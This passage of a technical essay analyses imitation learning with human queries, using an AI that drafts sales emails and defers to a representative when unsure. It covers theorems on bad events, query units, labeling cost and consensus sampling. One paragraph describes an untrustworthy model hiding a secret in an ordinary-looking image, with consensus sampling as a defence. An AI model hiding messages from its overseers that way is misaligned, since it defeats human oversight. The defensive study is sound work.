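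Suppose the office has 1,000 old replies, each scored between 0 and 1, and 531,441 candidate models, as in the travel agency simulation. With 98% confidence, the imitator's average score is at most 0.14 below the representative's if she never varies, or 0.18 if she does. With 10,000 replies, these limits fall to 0.014 and 0.058. They are the same whether replies are 20 or 2,000 tokens long. The limit falls more slowly when the representative varies because it depends on $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of old replies. Foster and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable in general.

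Half a million candidates is very few compared with the possible settings of a network with 1.5 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. For that network, the formula gives no information with fewer than about 17 billion replies. Trained networks learn from far less data than this simple count implies, so the result is better evidence about the effect of length than about how many emails an office needs.

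The limit does not depend on the horizon $H$ if three conditions hold. First, one of the candidate models must be exactly right. Second, the number of candidates must not grow with the length of the reply, which usually means using the same network at every position. A separate network for each of 200 positions would make $\log|\Pi|$ 200 times as large, so the limit would again depend on the horizon. Third, the total score must stay within a fixed range. If every token can earn a point, the number of replies needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $H$ for a demonstrator who never varies, and in the worst case as $H^2$ for one who does.

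Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the demonstrator about the learner's own mistakes during training can't improve the worst case. This weakens the argument that long episodes alone make it necessary to collect labels at each step, but it doesn't affect the argument for deferring at run time.

They also give a two-step example where asking during training helps greatly. The demonstrator's first action follows a pattern that is too complicated to learn from a reasonable amount of data, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A learner that can ask about its own mistakes only needs to learn the correction.

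Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse, and in the Atari game it did slightly better. In their language experiment, however, the imitator fell further short of the expert when the strings were longer. The expert was a small transformer that had learned to close three kinds of brackets in the right order, and the imitator was a second transformer with the same architecture. They scored each completed string as valid or invalid.

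Their explanation is that longer strings need a more complex expert, so the set of candidates has to grow too. The expert's weights grew with length, which fits, but weight size is only a rough measure of complexity. A long email probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking task, since it has more prices and promises to keep consistent than a short one.

The result also depends on having a limited set of distinct actions. A robot arm that should turn 10 degrees and turns 10.001 has chosen a different action, so the total variation between two deterministic policies can be 1 even if they are almost identical. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system naturally recovers from small disturbances.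 The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections when something goes wrong. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a similar reason, which is that training on demonstrations checks the imitator against the expert only near the expert's own path.

In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be difficult, ordinary imitation went badly off course. A model that could represent several possible actions did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. But doing nothing beat all the learned policies, because the system settles by itself.

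### When no candidate model is right

Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption of realizability and ask how much worse the trained imitator can be than the best model on the list. With unlimited data, they look for the smallest factor $C$ such that

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q_{\text{trained}})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q_\pi).$$

For log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$. In some constructed cases, the best model has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ and the trained one has about $\varepsilon^2H$. Leaving constants aside, a squared distance of 0.0001 could become 0.02 for a 200-token reply, and training on more old emails wouldn't reduce it.

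Two hypothetical candidates, one with clustered errors and one with spread-out errors, show why this happens. Model X imitates the representative perfectly except with one client in 1,000, when it gives every token the representative writes a tenth of the right probability. Model Y is slightly wrong everywhere, with a KL divergence of 0.002 at every token.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is wrong | One reply in 1,000 | Slightly, everywhere |
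| KL divergence per reply | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Squared Hellinger distance per reply | At most 0.002 | About 0.19 |

Training with log loss picks Y because its loss is lower, at 0.40 against 0.46 for X. An office that counts bad emails would prefer X, which sends a hopeless reply to only one client in 1,000. Log loss adds up the errors on all 200 tokens of that reply, while Hellinger distance counts the reply once.

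Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training method that sums a separate loss for each token can have a factor $C$ that grows in proportion to $H$. But the best model's error in their construction is only $2^{-H}$, so the result may have little bearing on models with larger errors. A different method keeps $C$ constant by comparing the probabilities that pairs of models give to complete episodes and limiting how much any one episode can count. It is impractical for large sets of models because it has to search for the model that does best in its worst comparison with another model.

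They also describe a compromise, in which the model learns in chunks of $K$ tokens and $C$ is about $H/K$. With 20-token sentences, $C$ would be 10 instead of 200. They prove this only for simple models with a vocabulary of two tokens, and the data and computing time needed rise at least exponentially with chunk length. The result still suggests that sentences could be a useful unit for training as well as for asking.

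Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the factor can be close to 1 at any length if KL divergence is used to measure both the trained imitator and the best model. The horizon instead appears in the error from limited data, which more data can reduce. They call the growth in Rohatgi and colleagues' factor an artifact of using Hellinger distance.

But both results fit the table. Y is the better model by KL divergence, so log loss correctly favors it by that measure. The problem is how heavily KL divergence penalizes X for one reply. I would not call that an artifact in a sales office, where the number of clients who get a bad email matters more than the number of bad tokens in each email.

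### Counting steps in tokens, sentences or replies

All these results concern separate episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove two further theorems about a single history that never restarts, for the imitator that asks when its top models disagree. Both theorems require a condition called fairness, which means that clients and the representative respond to an email the same way no matter who wrote it.

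Write $P^i$ for the distribution of the first $t$ actions and observations when the imitator is running and sometimes asking, and $P^d$ for the distribution when the representative makes every choice. $E$ is again the event that her true policy stays in the top set, and $S$ is the limit from Theorem 1, which is proportional to the number of possible actions. Theorem 4 is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t\bigl(P^i(\cdot\mid E)\,\|\,P^d(\cdot\mid E)\bigr)\le\frac{S^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3}-\log(1-\alpha/w).$$

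The main term comes from the queries. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for any action is at most the representative's, and asking her adds $\theta_q$ times her probability. The total is therefore at most $1+\theta_q$ times her probability, which adds at most $\theta_q$ to the KL divergence. The expected sum of the query probabilities is at most $S^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, so the divergence grows no faster than that, apart from corrections for conditioning on $E$.

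The average divergence per step goes to zero, but the total can keep growing, so Pinsker's inequality may eventually give no information about the history as a whole. Because the imitator's distribution comes first in this divergence, the divergence would be infinite if the imitator did something the representative never would. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the imitator would cause no event that the representative never would, though there may be events that only the representative would cause.

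Theorem 5 is about bad events. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, such as giving away a year's profit, and let $p$ be its probability when the representative makes every choice. Then

$$P^i(B\cap E)\le\frac{t^2S}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2S}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This limit goes to zero as $p$ does, without any cap on how bad the event is. But it falls very slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube of $\log(1/p)$.

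Changing the unit changes $t$ and the number of possible actions, $|\mathcal A|$. It needn't change $\alpha$ or $w$, because the chain rule turns each token model into a sentence or reply model with the same prior weight. The table shows the part of Theorem 4's limit that depends on the unit, for 1,000 emails and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Unit | $t$ | $t^{2/3}$ | Possible actions | $\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^{1/3}t^{2/3}$ |
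|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 200,000 | 3,420 | 50,000 | $1.3\times10^5$ |
| Sentence | 10,000 | 464 | $10^{94}$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Reply | 1,000 | 100 | $10^{940}$ | $2\times10^{315}$ |

Grouping tokens into larger units reduces the number of steps, but it increases the number of possible actions so much that the limit gets worse for any vocabulary of more than four tokens. If the imitator chose among only five standard replies, the last figure would be 171, and whole replies would have the lowest limit. The representative would also have to use only those five replies, because otherwise the true policy would no longer be on the list.

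The factor $|\mathcal A|$ enters when the proof converts a sum of squared gaps, one for each action, into the square of the sum of the gaps. That step allows for the case where all $10^{940}$ replies contribute equally, so the enormous figures don't show that larger units are more dangerous.

A direct argument, which is not in the paper, favors larger units. If each whole reply is one action, the factor $1+\theta_q$ applies once per reply, so as long as the true policy is in the top set, no kind of reply can become more than twice as likely as if the representative wrote it. If each token is an action, the factor applies 200 times in a 200-token reply, and with a query probability of 1% at every token, the limit rises to $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3 times. However, the reply-level imitator is more likely to ask about any given reply. It would also have to add up the lowest probabilities of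 $10^{940}$ possible replies, which no computer can do.

Neither argument gives much protection over a long run of tokens. With the generous values $w=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $S$ is $2.4\times10^{10}$. Theorem 5 then guarantees less than a 1% chance of disaster over 200,000 tokens only if the disaster's probability under the representative is less than about one in $10^{20{,}000{,}000}$. The direct argument, with a doubling at every token, requires about one in $10^{60{,}000}$. Theorem 5 gives the stronger guarantee only in runs of more than about seven trillion tokens. It shows that a sufficiently unlikely disaster stays unlikely, but it gives no useful assurance about a one-in-a-million mistake.

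### Errors among the emails that the system sends

Selective generation limits the false discovery rate, which covers only the emails the system itself sends. The quantity in Theorem 5 covers everything that happens, including emails the representative writes after a query. Either can be low when the other isn't.

Suppose an imitator asks about every email in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the remaining run it sends one email without asking, and that email is wrong. The chance that it sends a wrong email during a run is 0.1%, but its false discovery rate (the share of emails sent without asking that are wrong) is 100%.

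Suppose a system sends all 1,000 emails with a false discovery rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, at least one client will almost certainly get a wrong email. If that email offers a discount the representative would never give, something that could not happen with her in charge is now almost certain to happen. But the false discovery rate is also 1% if every email is wrong in one run out of 100 and none are wrong in the other 99. In that case, the chance that a run contains any wrong email is only 1%.

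The chance that the system sends a wrong email in any single case is the false discovery rate times coverage, the share of emails it sends. To find the chance that it sends a wrong email at some point in a whole run, the office would also need to know how the errors cluster.

The two approaches also define error differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare each answer with a correct one, while Cohen and colleagues compare the imitator with a person who makes mistakes. If a reviewer would reject 3% of the representative's own emails, a perfect imitator has a total variation distance of zero from her and a false discovery rate of 3%. A system that withholds exactly those emails lowers its false discovery rate to zero, but the emails it sends then have a total variation distance of 0.03 from hers.

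## How the unit changes the number of queries and the human's work

Suppose the imitator is unsure about 1% of its tokens, independently for each token. In 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each, it will be unsure of about 2,000 tokens. If it asks about single tokens, the sales representative gets about 2,000 requests and writes one token for each. If it asks about larger units, it has to draft each unit first, and it hands over any unit that contains at least one doubtful token. The probability of handing over a unit is $1-0.99^{20}$ for a 20-token sentence and $1-0.99^{200}$ for a 200-token reply.

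| Unit | Chance that she gets it | Queries | Tokens she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sentence | 18% | 1,821 | 36,400 |
| Reply | 87% | 866 | 173,200 |

Asking the human for whole sentences instead of single tokens reduces the number of requests by only 9%, because two doubtful tokens rarely fall in the same sentence. It also gives the human 18 times as much to write. When the imitator asks for whole replies, the human writes 87% of all the text, so the imitator saves little work.

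However, the doubtful tokens probably cluster. If the imitator is uncertain whether she would offer a discount, it will be uncertain about most of the sentence that announces her decision. Suppose the same 2,000 doubtful tokens fall in 200 sentences, ten in each, with two such sentences in each of 100 replies. Then the imitator can cover all of them with 200 sentence queries, for which she writes 4,000 tokens, or with 100 reply queries, for which she writes 20,000.

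To compare the units, we need to count the time each interruption takes. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to read the client's email and the draft before she can answer, then writes one token per second. Writing all 1,000 replies herself would take 64 hours.

| Unit | Scattered doubts: queries | Hours | Clustered doubts: queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000 | 17.2 | 2,000 | 17.2 |
| Sentence | 1,821 | 25.3 | 200 | 2.8 |
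| Reply | 866 | 55.3 | 100 | 6.4 |

When doubts are scattered, asking per token makes the least work for the human if she takes less than about two and a half minutes to read each request, and asking per whole reply makes the least if she takes longer. Asking per sentence is never the best choice in this case. When doubts are clustered, asking per sentence makes the least work for any reading time between about one second and 160 seconds.

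The 17.2 hours for clustered token queries is too high if she can answer ten requests about one sentence without rereading the email. If she reads the email once per sentence, the total falls to 2.2 hours, slightly less than for sentence queries. Once she has typed "Unfortunately", the imitator may also be able to finish the sentence without further help. She would then get only 200 token queries, which would take 1.7 hours. So the number of times she has to return to an email she has stopped thinking about can matter more than the number of tokens she writes.

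### The minimum rule for a block of tokens

Cohen and colleagues' imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top-set model gives it. If it treats a block of tokens as a single action, it asks less often than it would under the cruder rule of handing over the block whenever one of its tokens is doubtful. Their paper does not include this result, which follows from the chain rule of probability.

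Let $h$ be the history before the block and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ the tokens in it. Each top model $\pi$ gives the block a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. For any one model, every factor in that product is at least as large as the lowest value that any top model gives the same token. The product is therefore at least as large as the product of those lowest values. Since this is true of every top model, it is true of the one that gives the block the lowest probability:

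$$\min_{\pi}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi(a_k\mid h,a_{<k})\;\ge\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\min_{\pi}\pi(a_k\mid h,a_{<k}).$$

The left side is the chance that an imitator working in blocks writes this block without asking, and the right side is the same chance for an imitator working in tokens. Summing each side over all possible blocks gives the chance that the corresponding imitator finishes the block without asking. So the block imitator is no more likely to ask about a block than the token imitator is to ask at least once within it. The top set can't change partway through the block and invalidate this comparison, because the weights change only when the demonstrator answers.

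The argument assumes that no observation arrives partway through the block. This is true for the tokens of a draft, but not for a block that spans two emails, because the imitator can't choose the second email until the client has replied to the first.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. One model gives A probability 0.6 at the first position and 0.4 at the second. The other gives A probability 0.4 and then 0.6. At each position, the lower of the two models' probabilities is 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B, so a token imitator asks with the remaining probability, 0.2.

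| Block | First model | Second model | Lower value | Product of the tokens' lower values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BA | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BB | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The block imitator asks with probability 0.20, while the token imitator asks at least once with probability 0.36. The models disagree about both tokens, but their disagreements cancel exactly for AA and BB. The block imitator is less likely to ask because it can use this cancellation, which the token imitator can't.

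A larger unit doesn't necessarily reduce how much the demonstrator writes. If an answer leaves the top set unchanged, the token imitator asks 0.4 times on average, so she writes 0.4 tokens. The block imitator asks 0.2 times on average and she writes two tokens each time, which is also 0.4. In the discount example, a larger unit makes her write more. If models A and B disagree only about the size of the discount, which is one token, the chance of a query is 0.4 whether the unit is a token or the 20-token sentence. With the sentence as the unit, she writes 20 tokens per query instead of one.

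Blocks help most when the models differ slightly at many positions. Suppose two models choose between two options at every position, and one gives the first option a probability of 50.5% while the other gives it 49.5%. The token imitator asks 1% of the time, as in the first table. With the weights held fixed, the block imitator would make about 350 queries over 1,000 replies if it asked by sentence, or about 110 if it asked by reply, compared with 1,821 and 866 under the crude rule. The representative would write about 7,000 tokens for the sentence queries or 22,000 for the reply queries. But if the 1% comes from occasional positions where the models disagree completely, the block rule saves nothing and the figures in the first table still apply.

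### Running the rule without listing every sentence

There are far too many possible sentences for the imitator to calculate its query probability in advance. But it doesn't need to know the number, since it only has to ask with that probability, and it can do so by sampling:

1. Pick any model in the top set and sample a block from it.
2. Have every model in the top set score that block.
3. Accept the block with probability equal to the lowest score divided by the score from the model that wrote it. Otherwise, ask.

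If the chosen model writes a block with probability 0.36 and the lowest score is 0.16, the imitator accepts the block with probability 0.16/0.36. The chance that the block is both written and accepted is then 0.16, as the rule requires. The same holds for every block, so the chance of rejection equals the query probability. This takes one draft and one score per top model, which is manageable for a handful of models but not for the largest top sets the theory allows.

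*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a closely related procedure with a different purpose, which is to combine several AI models, some of which may be untrustworthy, so that a few bad ones can't do much harm. For example, one model might hide a secret in an ordinary-looking picture. Nobody could detect the secret by inspecting the picture, but that model would give the picture a much higher probability than the others would.

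Their algorithm samples an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to $R$ times, and then abstains. With $s=1$ and a single try, it produces each output with the lowest probability any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. An imitator that asked instead of abstaining would follow the block rule.

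Trying again reduces the number of queries. In the discount example, a second try would cut the chance of asking from 0.4 to 0.16. But the imitator would then offer 20% with probability 0.14, and if model A is right, the representative does so with probability only 0.1. The imitator would no longer be guaranteed never to take an action, on its own, more often than she would. Kalai and colleagues prove that with $s=1$, the chance of any kind of bad output is at most $R$ times its chance under the safest model. A designer could use this limit to trade queries against risk, but it applies to each prompt separately, and small risks add up over many emails.

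Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, so the algorithm could abstain most of the time. Abstention becomes more likely as the text gets longer. If two models split every token 60–40 in opposite directions, a block imitator queries about 63% of 20-token sentences, while a token imitator has a 99% chance of querying at least once per sentence. For a 200-token reply, both chances are above 99%. With $s=1$, a single bad model can also force the algorithm to abstain. One wrong model in the top set could then make the imitator send the representative every reply until her answers lowered that model's weight.

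The representative has to write each block from scratch for the comparison with her own policy to hold. Correcting the rejected draft might be much quicker, but some of the wording would then be the imitator's. She might leave in a sentence because it was good enough, even though she would never have written it herself.

The proven limit on queries is much higher for blocks than for single tokens, even though the imitator asks less often. As with Theorem 4, this is because Theorem 1's limit depends on the number of possible actions, which rises from 50,000 for a token to about $10^{94}$ for a 20-token sentence.

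The inequality for blocks doesn't give a better limit, because it compares the two imitators at a single moment, when their models have the same weights. After the first query they have received different answers, and over 1,000 emails either could make more queries.

### Paying for each episode or each label

The question of units also arises when the demonstrator's answers serve only as training data. Researchers there compare asking with behavior cloning, which is ordinary training on records of the demonstrator at work. Foster and colleagues count complete episodes and find that asking about the learner's own mistakes can't improve the worst case. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels and reach a more favorable conclusion about asking.

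Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label at a time. In each round, the learner runs its current policy for an episode and picks one of the states it visited at random. The expert says what she would have done there, and the learner updates its policy. DAgger usually has the expert label all $H$ steps of the episode, so the learner gets $H$ labels about one policy before it can improve. Li and Zhang explain that this delay can increase the number of labels needed by a factor of $H$.

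Their comparison needs a few symbols:

- $R$ is the highest total reward that an episode can earn.
- $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.
- $B$ is the number of candidate policies.
- $C$ is the price of one requested label, measured in state–action pairs from ordinary demonstrations. Li and Zhang assume that it is at least 1.

With $N_{\text{off}}$ demonstrated episodes, the shortfall of behavior cloning (how far its average reward is below the expert's) is at most about

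$$\frac{R\log B}{N_{\text{off}}},$$

leaving out constants and smaller factors. With $N_{\text{int}}$ requested labels, STAGGER's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\mu H\left(\log B+2\log(1/\delta)\right)}{N_{\text{int}}}.$$

With the budget for $N_{\text{int}}$ requested labels, the designer could instead collect $CN_{\text{int}}/H$ demonstrated episodes, which would give cloning a limit of about $RH\log B/(CN_{\text{int}})$. Apart from constants, this limit differs from STAGGER's only in having $R/C$ in place of $\mu$, so STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$.

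Suppose clients score each email between 0 and 1, so $R=1$. If one wrong token can ruin a reply beyond repair, $\mu$ is also 1, and since $C$ is at least 1, asking has no advantage. Now suppose the representative can recover well enough that one wrong token lowers the score by at most 0.05. With 531,441 candidate policies and 98% confidence, 2,000 token labels would limit the shortfall to about 0.11. Foster and colleagues' formula gives 0.14 for 1,000 complete replies, containing 200,000 tokens, by a representative who never varies.

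But on the earlier assumptions, a requested token takes her 31 seconds, while a token in a reply she writes from start to finish takes 1.15 seconds, including the time to read the client's email. $C$ is therefore about 27, which is higher than $R/\mu=20$. If her old replies are in the sent folder, using them takes almost none of her time, and $C$ is far higher. Asking would make sense only once the office had used up its old emails, or for situations that never come up in them.

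Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The experts were trained neural networks that always choose the same action in the same state. When a requested label was counted as the same effort as a demonstrated one, STAGGER learned faster and more reliably than cloning. With half as many annotations, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks. The gains were smaller on the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. For the Walker robot, Li and Zhang suggest that asking could still be worthwhile if each requested label took three times as much effort as a demonstrated one.

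The conditions behind these results differ from those in the sales office. The proofs assume a deterministic expert, but the representative varies her wording. They also assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that actions are discrete, although the simulated robots have continuous actions. The learner never acts on the expert's answers, so its requests are queries, not deferrals. Li and Zhang also don't count the steps taken to run the learner's policy. STAGGER may run up to 1,000 steps to obtain one label, which is fine in a simulator but not if each episode involves a real client.

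They also note that a short run of corrections from a person who has taken over may take less effort than labeling the same states separately, but they leave estimating that effort to future work. The same issue arises with rereading the email, because counting every label equally treats ten labels from one sentence as the same effort as ten from different emails.

### Starting from old demonstrations

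An office with some old emails doesn't have to choose between cloning and asking. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any of the demonstrations. It then runs STAGGER on the candidates that remain. Its shortfall is at most of the order of the smaller of two quantities, one for each source of data:

$$\min\left(\frac{R\log(\tilde B/\delta)}{N_{\text{off}}},\;\frac{\mu H\log(B_{\text{bc}}/\delta)}{N_{\text{int}}}\right).$$

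Here $B_{\text{bc}}$ is the number of candidates left after the demonstrations. $\tilde B$ is the number of policies one can make by using a different candidate at each step, which may be as high as $B^H$. In that case the first quantity is $H$ times worse than for plain cloning. Li and Zhang suspect this is a weakness of the proof.

Combining demonstrations with questions can do much better than the formula implies, as an invented driving problem shows. The expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally she drifts onto a safe slope and steers back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a driver who doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the episode. The expert never visits the rest area, so a learner that only watches her never sees how to leave it. A learner that starts with no demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before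 it can learn anything else. With enough demonstrations to cover the cliff edge, the learner survives long enough to reach the rest area, where a few questions are enough to learn the way out.

In this problem, with $S$ states, the combined method requires human work on the order of $S+C$, while cloning requires at least on the order of $HS$ and STAGGER at least on the order of $HSC$. Li and Zhang designed the problem to produce this gap, but the situation is plausible. The representative's old emails show how she handles ordinary requests, but not how she would withdraw a 40% discount, because she has never offered one.

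The advantage was smaller on the simulated robots, where the tasks were not designed to favor the combination. When requested and demonstrated labels counted as equal work, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, except on Ant, where it did better. When a requested label counted as twice as much work as a demonstrated one, WARM-STAGGER did better than either method alone on all four tasks, if it started with a suitable number of demonstrations.

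### Charging an episode for its first query

STAGGER asks about a randomly chosen state, while the learner in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) decides at every step whether to request a label. The algorithm, RAVIOLI, keeps a separate estimate of the expert's choices for each step of the episode. At each state, it takes the action it estimates the expert is most likely to choose. It then computes the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, and asks the expert if models that still fit the expert's past answers could differ from its estimate by enough to close that margin. RAVIOLI acts before it asks, so this too is a query and not a deferral.

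RAVIOLI aims to match a policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. If the representative opens 60% of her emails with "Thanks", it would learn to open all of them that way, and so it isn't an imitator in the strict sense. But the limit on its queries shows clearly what happens when a count of single-step queries has to cover whole episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of queries over $T$ episodes is at most

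$$H\sum_{h=1}^{H}T_{\varepsilon,h}+\frac{H}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Reg}_h\,\mathfrak{E}_h$$

for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. $T_{\varepsilon,h}$ is the number of episodes in which the policy that RAVIOLI is trying to match faces a close call at step $h$, meaning a state where the expert's own margin is $\varepsilon$ or less. $\mathrm{Reg}_h$ measures how much the learner's predictions at that step lose to the best model in hindsight. $\mathfrak{E}_h$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times in a row that a new situation can surprise a learner who has nearly the right answer for all the earlier ones.

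For a problem with one step per episode, the limit is the same without the factor of $H$ in front. As long as RAVIOLI doesn't ask, its action is (with high probability) the one it is trying to match, so it stays on the right path. Once it asks, it may already have taken a wrong action. From then on it could be anywhere, and the close calls on the right path no longer indicate how often it will be unsure. The limit has the factor of $H$ because it in effect allows for a query at every remaining step, so an episode with one query may have up to $H$ of them.

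If 30 of the 1,000 replies each contain one close call, the first term allows 6,000 queries. The representative would also write 6,000 tokens if she wrote those 30 replies from scratch. So we can't conclude from the guarantee that asking token by token saves her any writing compared with handing her the whole reply at the first doubt. RAVIOLI may well make far fewer than 6,000 queries in practice. In a simulated pole-balancing task, Sekhari and colleagues found that it performed as well as learners that query at every step, while making many fewer queries.

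The second term can grow even faster. If all 200 positions in an email contribute equally, the outer factor and the sum each multiply the term by 200, making it 40,000 times as large as for one position. This is partly because the learner makes a separate estimate for each step, so it can't use what it has learned about one position at any other.

Natural variation also raises the number of queries. If the representative opens half her emails with "Thanks" and half with "Good", her margin is zero at the first word of every reply, and the first term becomes 200,000, one query for every token in the office's outgoing mail. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can learn to stop asking about such choices because it only has to estimate how often she uses each word, while RAVIOLI has to determine which one she uses more.

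The number of queries needed must depend partly on how surprising the situations can be. For the one-step problem, Sekhari and colleagues describe a set of models in which each wrong model differs from the truth in only one situation. With this set, a learner that asks fewer than 1,000 times over a million rounds can make about 1,000 more mistakes than the best policy.

### One sitting after each episode

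A system can also choose its questions one state at a time but ask them all together. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) tests this with an algorithm called CRSAIL. The learner completes an episode on its own, and the system then asks the expert what she would have done in each unfamiliar state.

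CRSAIL measures how unfamiliar a state is by its distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has already labeled. To set the cutoff, the designer picks a target query rate and runs the first version of the policy for several episodes. If the target is 90%, the cutoff is the distance that 90% of the visited states exceed. The method comes from split conformal prediction, but the usual guarantee doesn't hold. The policy changes during training, so new states aren't drawn from the same source as the old ones, and successive states in an episode resemble each other. Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe the target as only nominal.

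They want the real query rate to fall well below it. The cutoff stays fixed while the set of labeled states grows, so the learner finds fewer states unfamiliar over time. When they recalculated the cutoff during training, the query rate mostly stopped falling.

The experiments compared CRSAIL with DAgger (which labels every state), ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger (which relies on disagreement among several copies of the policy). They left out LazyDAgger because it often failed to ask for help in early trials. The experts were trained programs. The table shows the number of labels each method used as a share of DAgger's, averaged over 25 runs per task.

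| | Balancing a double pendulum | Pushing an object | Hopping on one leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% | 54.2% | 86.2% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% | 64.5% | 27.6% |
| CRSAIL | 3.4% | 28.3% | 36.7% |

CRSAIL's best policies earned between 102% and 108% of the expert's reward on average, so it saved labels without performing worse than the expert. It used more labels than ThriftyDAgger on the hopping task, where the expert usually falls after a few hops. The expert's demonstrations on that task therefore mix good and bad behavior, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest that this makes a state's familiarity a less reliable sign of whether the learner needs help there.

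The target rate is a poor predictor of how many labels the learner requests. On the pendulum task, the target was 93%, but the learner asked about only 3% to 4% of the states it visited. Lower targets saved labels, but fewer runs reached the expert's level. On the pushing task, all runs reached that level with a target of 93%, but only 60% to 80% did with a target of 50%, depending on how many demonstrations they started with.

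The pushing task also shows that a method can reduce the number of labels without reducing the number of interruptions. Training consisted of 20 episodes of 100 steps. CRSAIL used about 28 labels per episode and DAgger used 100, but both needed the expert only once per episode. On the earlier assumptions about the representative's time, 28 token labels from the same email would take her about a minute if she read the email once, and over 14 minutes if she had to reread it for each label. A program doesn't have this problem, and these experiments don't show how well a person can label isolated moments after an episode has ended.

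For text, the office could hold the same kind of session before sending the email. The imitator would finish its draft, mark the doubtful tokens and ask about all of them together. But it would have to be ready to rewrite the draft after her first answer, because changing "40" to "10" also changes what the rest of the email should say.

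## What one requested human label means

Suppose the sales representative reads a draft that offers a 40% discount and changes "40" to "10". Her edit shows that she objected to 40, but not whether 10 is what she usually offers, what she thinks is best for this client, or just the smallest change that made the email acceptable. It also doesn't show what she thought of the other 199 tokens.

### Four kinds of answer

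The learner uses Bayes' rule to multiply each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the human's answer. Cohen and colleagues apply this rule to samples of what the human writes next. The other three rows of the table extend their rule and don't come from a paper.

| Kind of label | The request | Multiply each model's weight by |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | "Write what comes next" | The probability that the model gives her text |
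| Best choice | "What is the best thing to write here?" | 1 if the model ranks her answer first, otherwise 0 |
| Correction | "Change anything that is wrong" | The probability that she would change those parts, make those replacements and leave the rest |
| Verdict | "Would you send this?" | The probability that she would approve (or reject) this draft |

The second row assumes she most often writes what she thinks is best. In the discount example, the most likely answer is "10" under model A and "20" under model B. Seeing "10" triples A's weight relative to B's if it is a sample, but rules out B if it is her best choice.

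A learner can go wrong by treating a sample as a best choice, or a best choice as a sample. An answer of "15", treated as a sample, doesn't help distinguish the two models, since both give it a probability of 0.3, but treated as a best choice it would rule out both. And if she answers "10" every time because she thinks it is best, a learner that treats her answers as samples will conclude that she never offers anything else. A person who normally writes emails quickly may think harder when a program stops to ask her about a number, so the request itself can turn a sample into a best choice.

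Interpreting a verdict requires information that the models don't contain, because she would approve many emails that she would rarely write. Suppose the designer estimates that she would approve a 20% discount with probability 0.3 if model A is right and 0.9 if model B is right. A rejection then favors A by seven to one, and an approval favors B by three to one. If she would approve the draft under either model, her approval doesn't change their relative weights.

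It is tempting to skip this step and add approved drafts to the training data as if she had written them. If the imitator writes draft $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and she approves it with probability $g(x)$, the approved drafts have the distribution

$$\frac{Q(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')\,g(x')}.$$

This matches her own writing, $P(x)$, only if $g(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)/Q(x)$. She would have to approve each draft at a rate proportional to how often she writes it divided by how often the imitator does, which no reviewer could do.

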